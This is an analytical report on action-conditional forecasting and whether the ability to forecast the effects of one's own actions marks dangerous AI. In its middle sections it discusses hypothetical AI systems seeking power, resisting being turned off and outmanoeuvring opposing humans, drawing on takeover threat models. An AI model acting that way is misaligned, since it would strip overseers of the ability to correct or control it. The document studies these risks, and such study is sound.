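# Whether civilian decision support already requires forecasting the effects of one's own actions

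## What an action-conditional forecast is

An action-conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if someone takes a stated action. A doctor who estimates a patient's chance of surviving with surgery and without it makes two such forecasts. A finance ministry makes one when it estimates next year's revenue under a higher fuel tax, and so does a shop when it estimates its sales at a lower price. Decision support is analysis or software that informs choices like these but leaves them to a person or an institution.

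These forecasts have become a subject in AI governance because some accounts of dangerous AI treat the ability to forecast the effects of one's own actions as the core of strategic capability. The reasoning is that a system that knows what each possible move would bring about can pick the one that serves its ends. If this "danger claim" is right, laboratories and regulators might measure the ability and put extra limits on models that have a lot of it. Whether they could do this without also restricting the doctor's software depends on what the ability is, and statisticians have fairly exact terms for describing it.

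### Three forecasts that look alike

Let Y be an outcome, such as a patient's death within a year, and let X be an action, such as giving the patient a drug. A plain forecast, written P(Y), is the probability of the outcome with no action specified. It assumes that people, including doctors, act as they usually do. An observational conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), is the probability of Y among the cases in which an observer sees X occur. An action-conditional forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to bring X about. Researchers also call it an interventional forecast.

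Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the do() notation. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) associates P(Y | X) with seeing and P(Y | do(X)) with doing, and gives the example of a firm that wonders what would happen if it doubled a price. The firm's sales records show how much customers bought when the price was high in the past. But those earlier rises had their own causes, perhaps a shortage or a rival's failure, and customers may react differently when the firm simply decides to raise the price.

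*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) formalizes this with a structural causal model, a list of rules that each set one variable's value from its causes and from unobserved background factors. In a hospital, one of these rules is that doctors look at each patient and decide whether to give the drug. To compute P(Y | X), one leaves every rule in place and looks only at the patients who got the drug. To compute P(Y | do(X)), one replaces the rule for the drug with "everyone gets it", leaves the other rules alone, and works out the results again.

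### A thousand patients

The two calculations can give opposite advice. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same disease, 500 are severely ill and 500 are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 400 of the severe patients and 100 of the mild ones. The drug helps both groups, lowering the death rate from 40% to 30% among severe patients and from 10% to 5% among mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
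|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

The plain forecast for the next thousand such patients is 205 deaths, or 20.5%, if the mix of patients and the doctors' habits stay the same. The observational conditional forecasts are 25% for treated patients and 16% for untreated ones, which makes the drug look harmful. If the hospital treats everyone, 150 of the 500 severe patients and 25 of the 500 mild patients die, or 17.5% overall. If it treats no one, 200 severe and 50 mild patients die, or 25% overall, which matches the observed death rate among treated patients only by coincidence. A manager who took 25% and 16% for the effects of treating and not treating would withdraw the drug and expect deaths to fall from 205 to 160, but they would rise to 250.

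Confounding misleads the manager. A common cause of the action and the outcome, here severity, makes P(Y | X) differ from P(Y | do(X)). Sicker patients are more likely to die and more likely to get the drug, so 80% of the treated group is severely ill, against 20% of the untreated group. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, because a million patients treated under the same habits would yield the same 25% and 16%, only more precisely.

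*Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) discusses a model that earlier researchers had built to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk of death, so that hospitals could treat those patients and send the others home. The model predicted that asthmatics were less likely to die, because the hospital's existing policy sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they got more aggressive treatment. The prediction was sound as a forecast of deaths under that policy, but using it to decide who could safely go home could have killed people.

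The two quantities are equal when no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Among severe patients, 30% of those who got the drug died. If severity is the only confounder, 30% is also the death rate that would follow from giving severe patients the drug. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) makes the same point about software agents, which can learn the effects of their actions from ordinary logs if they condition on the full state of their surroundings, there is no unobserved common cause, and they have enough data on the relevant actions and states. Much of the difficulty of action-conditional forecasting is therefore in knowing whether the data leave out a relevant factor.

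### Questions about a past case

A counterfactual in the strict sense starts from a case whose outcome is known and changes one thing in it, while all three forecasts concern cases whose outcome is still open. An example is whether a severely ill patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. Pearl writes such a quantity as P(y_x | x′, y′), the chance of outcome y under action x for someone who in fact received x′ and had outcome y′.

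Even a perfect experiment can fail to show whether a patient who died after taking a drug would have lived without it. The severe patients' death rates, 30% with the drug and 40% without, fit a drug that saves 10% of patients and harms nobody. They fit a drug that saves 40% of patients and kills a different 30% equally well. In the first case the patient would have died anyway, and in the second the drug was fatal. Nobody can rerun the year without the drug to find out which is true. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) explains that an answer requires a model of the mechanism itself. One uses the model to infer the background factors that must have been at work in this patient, then recomputes the outcome with those factors held fixed and the action changed.

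Usage varies between fields. Schulam and Saria, like many epidemiologists, use "counterfactual" for forecasts of a patient's future under different treatments. This report calls them action-conditional forecasts because they estimate P(Y | do(X)), which is what someone needs to choose between future actions. The strict counterfactual is for questions of blame and compensation, which depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

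### Ways of obtaining one

The most trusted method is the randomised experiment. If a coin toss decides which of the 1,000 patients get the drug, each group of about 500 will have about 250 severe and 250 mild patients, and the death rates will come out near 17.5% and 25%. Researchers don't need to measure severity, or even know that it matters, because the coin toss doesn't depend on any trait of the patients. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, regard randomisation as the best way to reduce reliance on expert knowledge of causes. But they note that the calculation is simple only if patients stick to their assigned treatment and stay in the study, and that in the complex systems health and social scientists study, a trial is often infeasible, too slow or unethical. A trial's result holds for the people and setting tested,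 so applying it elsewhere requires a further assumption. Pearl notes that differences between the experiment and the place of use threaten the validity of every such study.

Without an experiment, analysts can adjust for confounders in existing records. Write Z for severity. The two quantities then differ only in their weights:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z)

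Both sums run over the values of Z. The observational forecast weights the death rates for severe and mild cases by their shares of the treated group, which gives 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. The adjusted forecast weights them by their shares of all patients, which gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. The same method can forecast the effect of a rule. If the hospital treated every severe patient and no mild one, 20% of all patients would die.

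The arithmetic is easy, but it rests on assumptions that are hard to meet. Schulam and Saria state two. Consistency means that the recorded outcome for a patient who got the drug is the outcome that giving the drug would produce, which fails if "the drug" in the records covers several doses. The other assumption is that the records contain every confounder. Adjustment also needs some patients of each kind in each treatment group, as Park and Lee show with a toy example of a clinic. Its doctors give one treatment to all the older patients and another to everyone else. In one version of the example, none of the older patients recover, against 37.5% of the rest, yet giving everyone the older patients' treatment would yield 40% recovery and giving everyone the other would yield 30%. Recording age would not be enough to reveal this, because no younger patient received the better treatment.

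No statistical test can confirm that the list of confounders is complete. Pearl points out that even in the simplest case, with a single common cause, the assumptions have no testable implications, so confidence in the estimate rests entirely on the analyst's beliefs about what causes what. Adjusting for every available variable doesn't solve the problem. Hernán and colleagues give the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant death. Birthweight is associated with both, so an automatic procedure might well adjust for it. But smoking itself lowers birthweight, and among low-birthweight babies, those of smokers die less often than those of non-smokers, so the adjustment can make smoking look beneficial. An expert leaves birthweight out because of its place in the causal chain, which can't be determined from the data alone.

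A third way is to build a model of the mechanism and run it under each action. An engineer who knows a car's mass, speed and tyre grip can compute where it will be if the driver does not brake, without records of unbraked cars. Hernán and colleagues observe that for systems with known rules, such as the board game Go, the distinction between prediction and causal inference does not matter for decisions, because a program can compute what follows from any move. This method assumes that the model's rules are correct and leave out nothing that matters. Hernán and colleagues judged in 2018 that nobody could build such a model for how different doses of epoetin, an anaemia drug, affect deaths among kidney patients, because too little was known about how molecular, individual and social causes combine.

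Software can also learn the mechanism from records, but it then has some of the same weaknesses as the records. *ActTime* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight forecasting methods on simulated buildings, traffic lights, greenhouses and warehouses. The paper's own system trained only on the outcomes of actions that someone had taken, and the simulators supplied the outcomes of other actions for the test. The researchers ranked the methods by accuracy on the actual course of events and again by accuracy on the effects of changed actions. On average, 17.8% of the pairs of methods changed order between the two rankings. The rankings mostly agreed, but accuracy on P(Y) did not guarantee accuracy on P(Y | do(X)). Outside a simulator, the second kind of accuracy is hard to measure because only one history happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) therefore tested forecasters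 on a computer game.

### Whose action

The danger claim concerns the effects of "one's own" actions, and that phrase has at least three meanings.

"One's own action" can mean the action of the person who uses the forecast. Schulam and Saria open with an example: if I choose not to treat this patient, is the patient likely to die? The doctor decides whether to treat, using a forecast that the software computes.

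It can also mean the action of an AI system that acts on its own, such as a program that steers a vehicle or sends orders to a supplier. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, shows how such a system can mispredict the results of its own actions. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert. The model then has to choose without being told, and it picks box 1 at random. In the records, the expert found the prize every time they opened box 1, so P(prize | box 1) is 100%. A system that treats its own pick as evidence will therefore predict success with certainty, whichever box it picks. The right figure is P(prize | do(box 1)), which is 50%. The expert's knowledge is the confounder here,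 as severity was among the patients.

The action can also be issuing the forecast itself. A forecast is performative if its publication or use changes the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, mention a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which draws drivers to the road and fills it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention, so the quantity of interest can be written in the same notation, as P(Y | do(issue this forecast)).

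Civilian decision support normally forecasts the effects of the user's action rather than the software's. A hospital wants to know what its drug will do, and a ministry what its tax will do. But the expression P(Y | do(X)) does not specify who does X. If a machine gave the drug in the same way to the same thousand patients, the forecast would still be 17.5%. So a system that can forecast the effects of a doctor's action has at least part of what it would need to forecast the effects of its own. This raises the question of whether the need for such forecasts can be a sign of danger if ordinary decisions need them too.

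## The argument that forecasting the effects of one's own actions is the dangerous ability

The case for treating such forecasts as a sign of danger has four steps:

1. Planning consists of action-conditional forecasts, a goal, and a search over possible actions.
2. A plain forecast does not tell its holder what to do.
3. Gaining power over people who resist requires planning around how they will respond.
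4. So the ability to forecast the effects of one's own actions is the part to watch.

This argument is reconstructed from several works on AI risk. None of them makes it in this form, and some suggest the opposite. The closest is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith worries about AI systems that have three properties at once. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. And they have "strategic awareness", meaning that the model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

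A strategically aware system could answer certain questions about as well as a person could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. Answering them requires action-conditional forecasts, and the second question concerns the system's own action. Carlsmith is concerned because power helps with almost any objective, so a planner that can work out the effects of having power may seek it. He treats this forecasting ability as one of several conditions for catastrophe, along with strong incentives to build such systems, flaws in their objectives, and people failing to correct the problem in time. He first put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

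### From forecaster to planner

Suppose an actor values the success of some project at 100 and can take one of three actions.

| Action | Chance of success | Expected value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 35% | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| C | 60% | 60 | 40 | 20 |

A planner lists the actions and, for each one, forecasts the chance of success, multiplies it by the value of success, and subtracts the cost. It then picks the action with the highest result, which here is B, even though C is more likely to succeed. Software that fills in the whole table and prints "B" is a planner, even if a person then decides whether to do B, whereas software that prints only the chances of success is a forecaster.

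The same forecasts serve any goal. If success were worth 200, C would be the best choice, with a net value of 80 against 60 for B and 35 for A. A rival who wanted the project to fail could use the forecasts to decide which action to block. The forecasts are therefore useful both to someone seizing power and to a hospital choosing treatments.

Forecast errors can lead the planner to choose a worse action. If the forecaster wrongly gives C a 70% chance of success, its net value appears to be 30, so the planner picks C and gets 20 on average instead of 25. But even accurate forecasts for A, B and C don't help the planner find a better action that nobody has listed. An action D with a 50% chance of success and a cost of 10 would have a net value of 40, but the planner would find it only by searching more widely.

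Carlsmith adds that a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it chooses its outputs in order to promote its own objectives. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, also distinguish the forecaster from the planner. They consider a system that has learned to predict what a set of cameras will show. If its users always take the action with the most happy humans in the predicted footage, the result may be a world in which people only look happy on camera. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this kind of direct planning is unsafe without some access to what the system has inferred about the world beyond the cameras, and they spend most of the paper looking for safer ways to use a predictor.

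They also argue that a pure predictor would not take over the world's computers to improve its predictions, because it makes the best prediction it can each time and doesn't try to make later ones easier. They allow that it might do so if it were predicting an agent that would. A forecaster that predicts what a capable planner will write next produces a plan, so keeping forecasting separate from planning depends partly on what people ask for.

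### Acting well without forecasting

One objection to the first premise is that much competent behaviour involves no forecast. A person who touches a hot stove pulls back without considering the alternatives. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that all intelligent behaviour could arise this way, from loops of perception and action with no internal model of the world. Many AI agents are "model-free", meaning they learn directly which action to take in which situation. If such an agent could gain power, anyone watching for forecasting ability might miss it.

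The best reply is a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), who prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" in many ways, but in the theorem it means an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the agent's action. This is a one-step forecast conditional on the agent's action. Because the agent in the theorem observes the whole state, no hidden confounder can bias the forecast.

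The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities do not change over time. The agent's choices are deterministic. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot whose task is to repair a machine through a series of steps or else to find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal of up to n steps, with n greater than 1, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability of some transition, an observer can then recover an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

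|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer gives the agent either-or goals and infers from the half it pursues which is more likely to succeed. For an optimal agent (δ = 0) that can handle 51 sub-goals, the observer can recover a 50% probability to within 10 percentage points, and with 201 sub-goals to within 5. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error with 51 sub-goals is still at most 14 points. But a very competent agent can still have learned little about unlikely events. With 51 sub-goals and an optimal agent, the bound for an event with a true probability of 1% is about 2 points, so the recovered figure could be anything from 0% to 3%.

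In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the recovered model still fell at about the rate the theorem gives as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

So an agent that is good at many long tasks must have the information that forecasts require. Richens and colleagues prove that the model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A second theorem shows that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action need no such model. The main result also doesn't cover an agent that is good at one fixed goal. The original proof applies only to environments that the agent observes in full, which excludes almost everything in politics or business. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability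 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to hidden states, random choices and less general agents.

The theorem therefore answers Brooks for broadly capable agents, which are the main concern in most of the literature on AI takeover. It shows that broad competence requires a predictive model, but it does not show the converse. A system can have an excellent predictive model without being an agent.

### What a plain forecast leaves out

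In the example above, if people in this position choose A, B and C equally often, the plain forecast of success is about 38%. This figure doesn't favour any of the three, which is the point of the second premise.

Yet people act on plain forecasts all the time. A walker who hears that it will rain takes an umbrella, and an opposition party that learns the government is about to fall starts preparing for an election. They can use these forecasts because the walker already knows what umbrellas do and the party has its own ideas about how to win votes. I think this saves the premise in a weaker form, since a plain forecast is never enough by itself. But a system that can't forecast the effects of actions could still give someone with a harmful plan the forecast they need.

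Evaluators treat plain forecasting as a sign of strategic ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), a paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and other institutes, lists nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test for. One is "political strategy", the social modelling and planning an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence where many parties are involved. The paper's example of a model with this capability is one that scores highly in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations.

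TakeOverBench, a website that displays AI models' benchmark scores, uses a measure of this kind on its *Political strategy* page. The measure is ForecastBench, a set of regularly updated questions about real events. The stated reason for using it is that forecasting is "a fundamental component of strategic planning". According to the page, ForecastBench does not directly measure political strategy, but performance in strategy games may not correspond to performance in real politics, and there are few alternatives.

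That is a reasonable choice for a website that needs some number, but it is in tension with the claim that forecasting the effects of one's own actions is the dangerous ability. If a plain forecast leaves out what a strategist most needs, a high score for plain forecasts is weak evidence of strategic ability. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such a gap in a strategy game, where language models' skill at plain forecasts did not consistently extend to predicting the effects of interventions.

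Telling a plain forecaster that an action has happened also does not reliably turn it into an action-conditional one. Hubinger and colleagues explain that a language model treats a prompt as an observation and infers what probably caused it. They imagine telling a model that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, but one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake, and would then make a very different forecast of the region's year. The second forecast would badly mislead someone deciding whether to move, because moving house does not cause earthquakes. The same confounding misled the hospital manager. To avoid it, the user has to specify that the action comes from a decision, and the model has to be able to use that information.

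### People who resist

The third premise rests on Carlsmith's contrast between accidents and adversaries. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, and it doesn't adapt when a clean-up team arrives. An agent that wanted to keep power would have to deal with people who were trying to take it away and would adapt to whatever it did.

A forecast that ignores such responses can lead to the wrong action. Suppose the 35% for action B assumes that nobody interferes, but a rival will notice half the time and cut the chance of success to 5%. The true chance of success is then 20%, B is worth only 10, and C becomes the best choice. The rival's reaction is part of the effect of doing B, so a correct P(Y | do(B)) has to include it. Shevlane and colleagues similarly list accurately predicting the effect of a lie on a human as one of the skills involved in deception.

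Something can do enormous harm without forecasting the effects of its own actions. Carlsmith himself mentions pathogens and computer viruses, which spread against determined opposition without planning anything. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can cause severe harm with AI systems that have little autonomy. They also describe how institutions could hand over more and more decisions to AI until humans can no longer take them back. In that case the AI system need not outmanoeuvre anyone, because people give it power willingly.

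Carlsmith answers that a system that doesn't seek power can cause only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't try to stop people from correcting it. That makes it harder to see how the harm could lead to human extinction or permanent loss of control. The argument seems right for an accident that people notice and want to stop. It is less convincing for slow delegation, where they may not notice, and it doesn't apply to misuse, where a human does the planning. The premise is best read as a claim about one kind of danger, in which an AI system gains power against human opposition. Someone who worries mainly about engineered pathogens has little reason to treat forecasting ability as the main warning sign.

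A system can also predict people's reactions without planning. Carlsmith lists this ability with translation and protein classification among tasks that don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at the levels of performance he saw in 2021.

### Why single out the forecasts

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion follows only with a further assumption. A planner needs forecasts, a goal, a search and some way of acting in the world, and a regulator could watch any of these.

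The best argument for watching the forecasts is that they are the bottleneck in planning. Anyone can write down a goal, and a computer can easily generate candidate actions, but accurate forecasts of what those actions would do are scarce. Richens and colleagues give this some support. They observe that an accurate world model is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. They also argue that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning such a model. On this view, a powerful forecaster needs only a goal and a search over actions to become a powerful planner, and both are easy to add.

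The board game Go is a problem for this argument. The earliest Go programs could compute the immediate effects of their moves perfectly, but they played badly because they could not search the enormous number of possible continuations or judge which positions were promising. A defender can answer that the relevant forecast is the chance of winning after a given move, which those programs estimated poorly. But that chance depends on how well the player will choose all the later moves. Over a long horizon, forecasting the effects of one's own action includes forecasting one's own future decisions, so forecasting becomes difficult to separate from planning. The argument works better for one-off decisions, such as whether to raise a price, than for long campaigns against an opponent.

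Some safety researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same division between forecasting and planning. Hubinger and colleagues believe that carefully conditioning predictive models is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to avoid agents altogether and build "passive oracles", which are essentially world models. Such proposals restrict planning but keep forecasting, so their supporters are unlikely to want strong forecasts to count as the sign of danger.

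Official and semi-official lists of risks don't single out forecasting either. Shevlane and colleagues list long-horizon planning separately from political strategy, and they expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several capabilities together. They deliberately leave out abilities useful for almost everything, such as understanding text and browsing the internet, even though these could also contribute to extreme harm. If doctors, ministries and firms all depend on action-conditional forecasts, there is a good case for leaving out the ability to make them too.

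The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is the closest thing to official recognition that forecasting the effects of one's own actions is the dangerous ability. Its safety chapter lists 14 model capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk, and the seventh is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". But the list also includes using tools and processing several kinds of media, such as text and images, which many harmless products do. The glossary defines a risk source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk alone or in combination with others. The chapter does not mention forecasting in its descriptions of the four risks that developers must always assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

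A developer that follows the Code must consider the list when identifying a model's risks, but the list does not limit how well a model may forecast. The Code is also voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can show they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. In a statement on the same site, drafters of the safety chapter write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's systemic-risk obligations. Those obligations concern the most advanced general-purpose models, so they would not cover a hospital's own treatment software, although they might cover a general model that the software relies on.

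### Necessary, sufficient, or evidence

"The part to watch" could mean that forecasting the effects of one's own actions is necessary for danger, sufficient for it, or evidence of it, and these readings have different consequences for policy.

If an AI system must be able to forecast the effects of its own actions to be dangerous in the relevant way, a test showing that it lacks this ability is reassuring. The theorem about general agents supports something close to this, at least for systems that would have to pursue many long goals in order to take power. But a necessary condition can be very common, even among harmless systems. Every dangerous AI system will need electricity, for example, but nobody proposes extra scrutiny for everything that uses electricity. Carlsmith acknowledges the same problem with his own threshold for advanced capabilities. He set it low enough to include systems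 that might pose little threat, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for risk.

None of the works above supports the claim that the ability to forecast the effects of one's own actions is sufficient to make a system dangerous. If it were, any system with that ability would be dangerous, including one that only answers a doctor's questions. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its full set of capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. Even *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a much more pessimistic essay, lists more conditions than this one ability. It argues that the goal-directedness and general capability an AI would need for very hard scientific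 work are sufficient for catastrophe if the AI is misaligned. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss strategic competence as one condition for an AI system to cause catastrophe autonomously, alongside capability, autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards.

The evidential reading is the most plausible, and its strength depends on how many harmless systems have the ability. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and that all 10 can forecast the effects of their own actions. If 99 of the 990 harmless systems can too, a system with the ability has a 10 in 109 chance of being dangerous. That is about 9%, or nine times the average, and might well justify a closer look. If 891 of the harmless systems have the ability, the chance is 10 in 901, or 1.1%, which is barely above the average of 1%. The ability is necessary for danger in both cases, but a regulator learns much from finding it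 only in the first. Which case is closer to reality depends largely on how many ordinary decisions require such forecasts.

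## Decisions for which a plain forecast is enough

A single clear case of decision support that works without action-conditional forecasts would refute the broadest objection to the danger claim, which is that all decision support needs them. If that objection were right, every useful decision tool would depend on the supposedly dangerous ability. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) comes close to this view, but it says only that decision support "often" needs predictions of outcomes under hypothetical interventions, which leaves room for exceptions.

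### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. One policymaker sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. Another faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance. The first needs only a prediction, because the best choice depends on whether it will rain, which the choice doesn't affect. The second needs to estimate the dance's effect, because the only reason to dance is that it might bring rain.

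An equation separates the two. Let X₀ be the action, Y the state of the world that matters (here, rain) and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, a function that the policymaker knows. Doing slightly more of the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the change in payoff that comes directly from the action while the state stays the same. The "(Y)" after it means that its size depends on the state, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Calculating it therefore requires a forecast of Y, even if the payoff function is known. After the plus sign, ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the action changes the state, and ∂π/∂Y is how much a change in the state affects the payoff. Kleinberg and colleagues label the first term "prediction" and the second "causation". Umbrellas don't affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the causation term disappears. Kleinberg and colleagues assume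 that a rain dance has no direct effect on the payoff, so for the dance only the causation term remains.

Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, getting wet is a loss of 10 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 2. Without the umbrella, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. With it, the loss is 2 whatever the weather, so taking it is better by 1. With these losses, the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 20%.

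Suppose the chance of rain is 30% without a rain dance, a farmer loses 10 if it doesn't rain, and the dance costs 2. The dance is worth doing only if it raises the chance of rain by more than 20 percentage points, to over 50%. The farmer can't decide from a weather forecast alone, however accurate, because the decision depends on how much the dance changes the chance of rain.

Taking an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, so P(rain | do(take umbrella)) equals P(rain) and the walker needs only the plain forecast. That forecast can use anything that helps predict rain, such as a falling barometer, whether or not it causes rain. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that machine learning therefore suits prediction problems, because it predicts accurately but gives few guarantees about causes.

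### Storms, staff and antibiotics

Storm warnings have the same structure. A harbour master who closes the port doesn't alter the storm, and so needs to know only how likely it is to arrive and how strong it will be. A hospital that schedules nurses for the number of patients it expects on Saturday is in much the same position. *A Systematic Review of the Outcomes of Utilization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers health care in the Middle East, lists forecasts of patient and equipment demand among the uses researchers have studied. Chipman (2017), in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, says that predicting tomorrow's website traffic has become relatively easy, but that predicting what raising the minimum wage would do is much harder.

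Some medical decisions also fit this pattern, although *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that using outcome predictions to guide treatment can cause harm. *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* models antibiotic prescribing, where a prescription has a benefit α if the patient has a bacterial infection and a downside β whether or not they do. The infection is already bacterial or not when the doctor decides. The doctor should prescribe if the probability of a bacterial infection is above β/α, just as the walker should take the umbrella above 2/10. The right values of α and β are unknown, so the researchers look for rules that treat the same number of bacterial infections with fewer prescriptions, which is an improvement whatever the values are.

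A plain forecast works in these cases only if it predicts something that people's response won't change. A storm warning changes the number of deaths, because people leave, but the storm stays the same. A government deciding whether to evacuate a town can therefore use a plain forecast of the flood. A plain forecast of five deaths would be almost useless, because it could mean that the flood will be mild or that the forecaster expects an evacuation.

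### When the action changes the state a little

Many decisions depend on a forecast of something the decision itself may change. Suppose a clinic expects 60 patients on Saturday, needs one nurse for every ten, and schedules six nurses. Good staffing shortens the wait, which may attract more patients. If one extra patient comes, six nurses are still about right, and the plain forecast was enough. If 20 extra patients come, the clinic is two nurses short, and it should have forecast demand separately for each level of staffing.

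The clinic has to judge in advance which of these is more likely. Its attendance records won't help much if it has always had six nurses on Saturdays. *Practical Problems of Statistical Learning* (2023) notes that it is often hard to tell whether a decision will affect the outcome being predicted. So even deciding that a plain forecast is good enough takes some judgement about effects, which is easy for umbrellas but may not be for a clinic.

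### Joint replacement among Medicare patients

Kleinberg and colleagues apply their distinction to hip and knee replacements. About 500,000 people a year have these operations through Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The surgery relieves the pain of osteoarthritis, but it costs roughly $15,000, is painful, and takes months to recover from. A patient who dies soon afterwards gets little benefit, and the researchers call such an operation futile. The forecast needed is therefore how long the patient will live. The researchers treat the benefit of surgery to a patient who does live as already well understood.

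The researchers used records from a 20% sample of Medicare beneficiaries. Of the 7.4 million people in the sample, 98,090 had a hip or knee replacement in 2010. Of these patients, 1.4% died within a month of surgery and 4.2% died between one and twelve months after it. The researchers fitted a model to 65,395 of the patients, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims from before the operation, such as age, other illnesses and use of health care. The model was a lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients so that variables with little predictive value drop out. They then ranked the remaining 32,695 patients by predicted risk and checked how many had died.

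| Riskiest patients | Died 1–12 months after surgery | Futile operations averted per year | Futile spending averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 | $30 million |
| Top 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 | $121 million |
| Top 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 | $158 million |
| Top 20% | 15.2% | 12,317 | $185 million |

(The text of the paper gives 56% for the top 1%, but the 43.5% in its table of results fits better with its statement that this group accounts for 10% of futile operations.)

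The last two columns come from a simulation, scaled up to all of Medicare, in which the riskiest patients' operations go to people who appeared eligible under Medicare's guidelines but had not had surgery. Replacing the riskiest 10% would avert 10,512 futile operations, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would not have died, nearly four for each futile operation averted. Even in the riskiest 1%, more than half the patients survived the year. The forecast clearly contains useful information, but whether to act on it depends on how one weighs a delay for some patients against a wasted operation for others.

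The study also needed some assumptions about effects. Surgery can itself kill, so the researchers left out deaths in the first month to keep the operation's own effect out of the prediction. This is sensible for a borderline case, although complications can also kill later. The researchers also considered whether the riskiest patients might gain most from surgery, and found that signs of greater need, such as doctor's visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

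The simulation also assumes that the model, which was trained on patients whom surgeons had chosen to operate on, is accurate for people who had not had surgery. This assumption is harder to check. If surgeons had passed over some of these people because of frailty that doesn't appear in insurance claims, their true risk would be higher than the model's estimate, and the swap would avert fewer futile operations than it does in the simulation.

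### From a prediction to a better outcome

*Lost in Translation* (2022), a study based on interviews with 15 education researchers, criticises the joint-replacement example for leaving out the intervention: what someone who sees the prediction would do differently to save money or reduce suffering. Doctors who see it might become overconfident or give patients less choice. In 12 of the 15 interviews, the researcher raised a similar gap in machine-learning papers about education. One pointed out that a school would find it hard to use even a 97% chance that a student will drop out if it can't find good teachers for that student.

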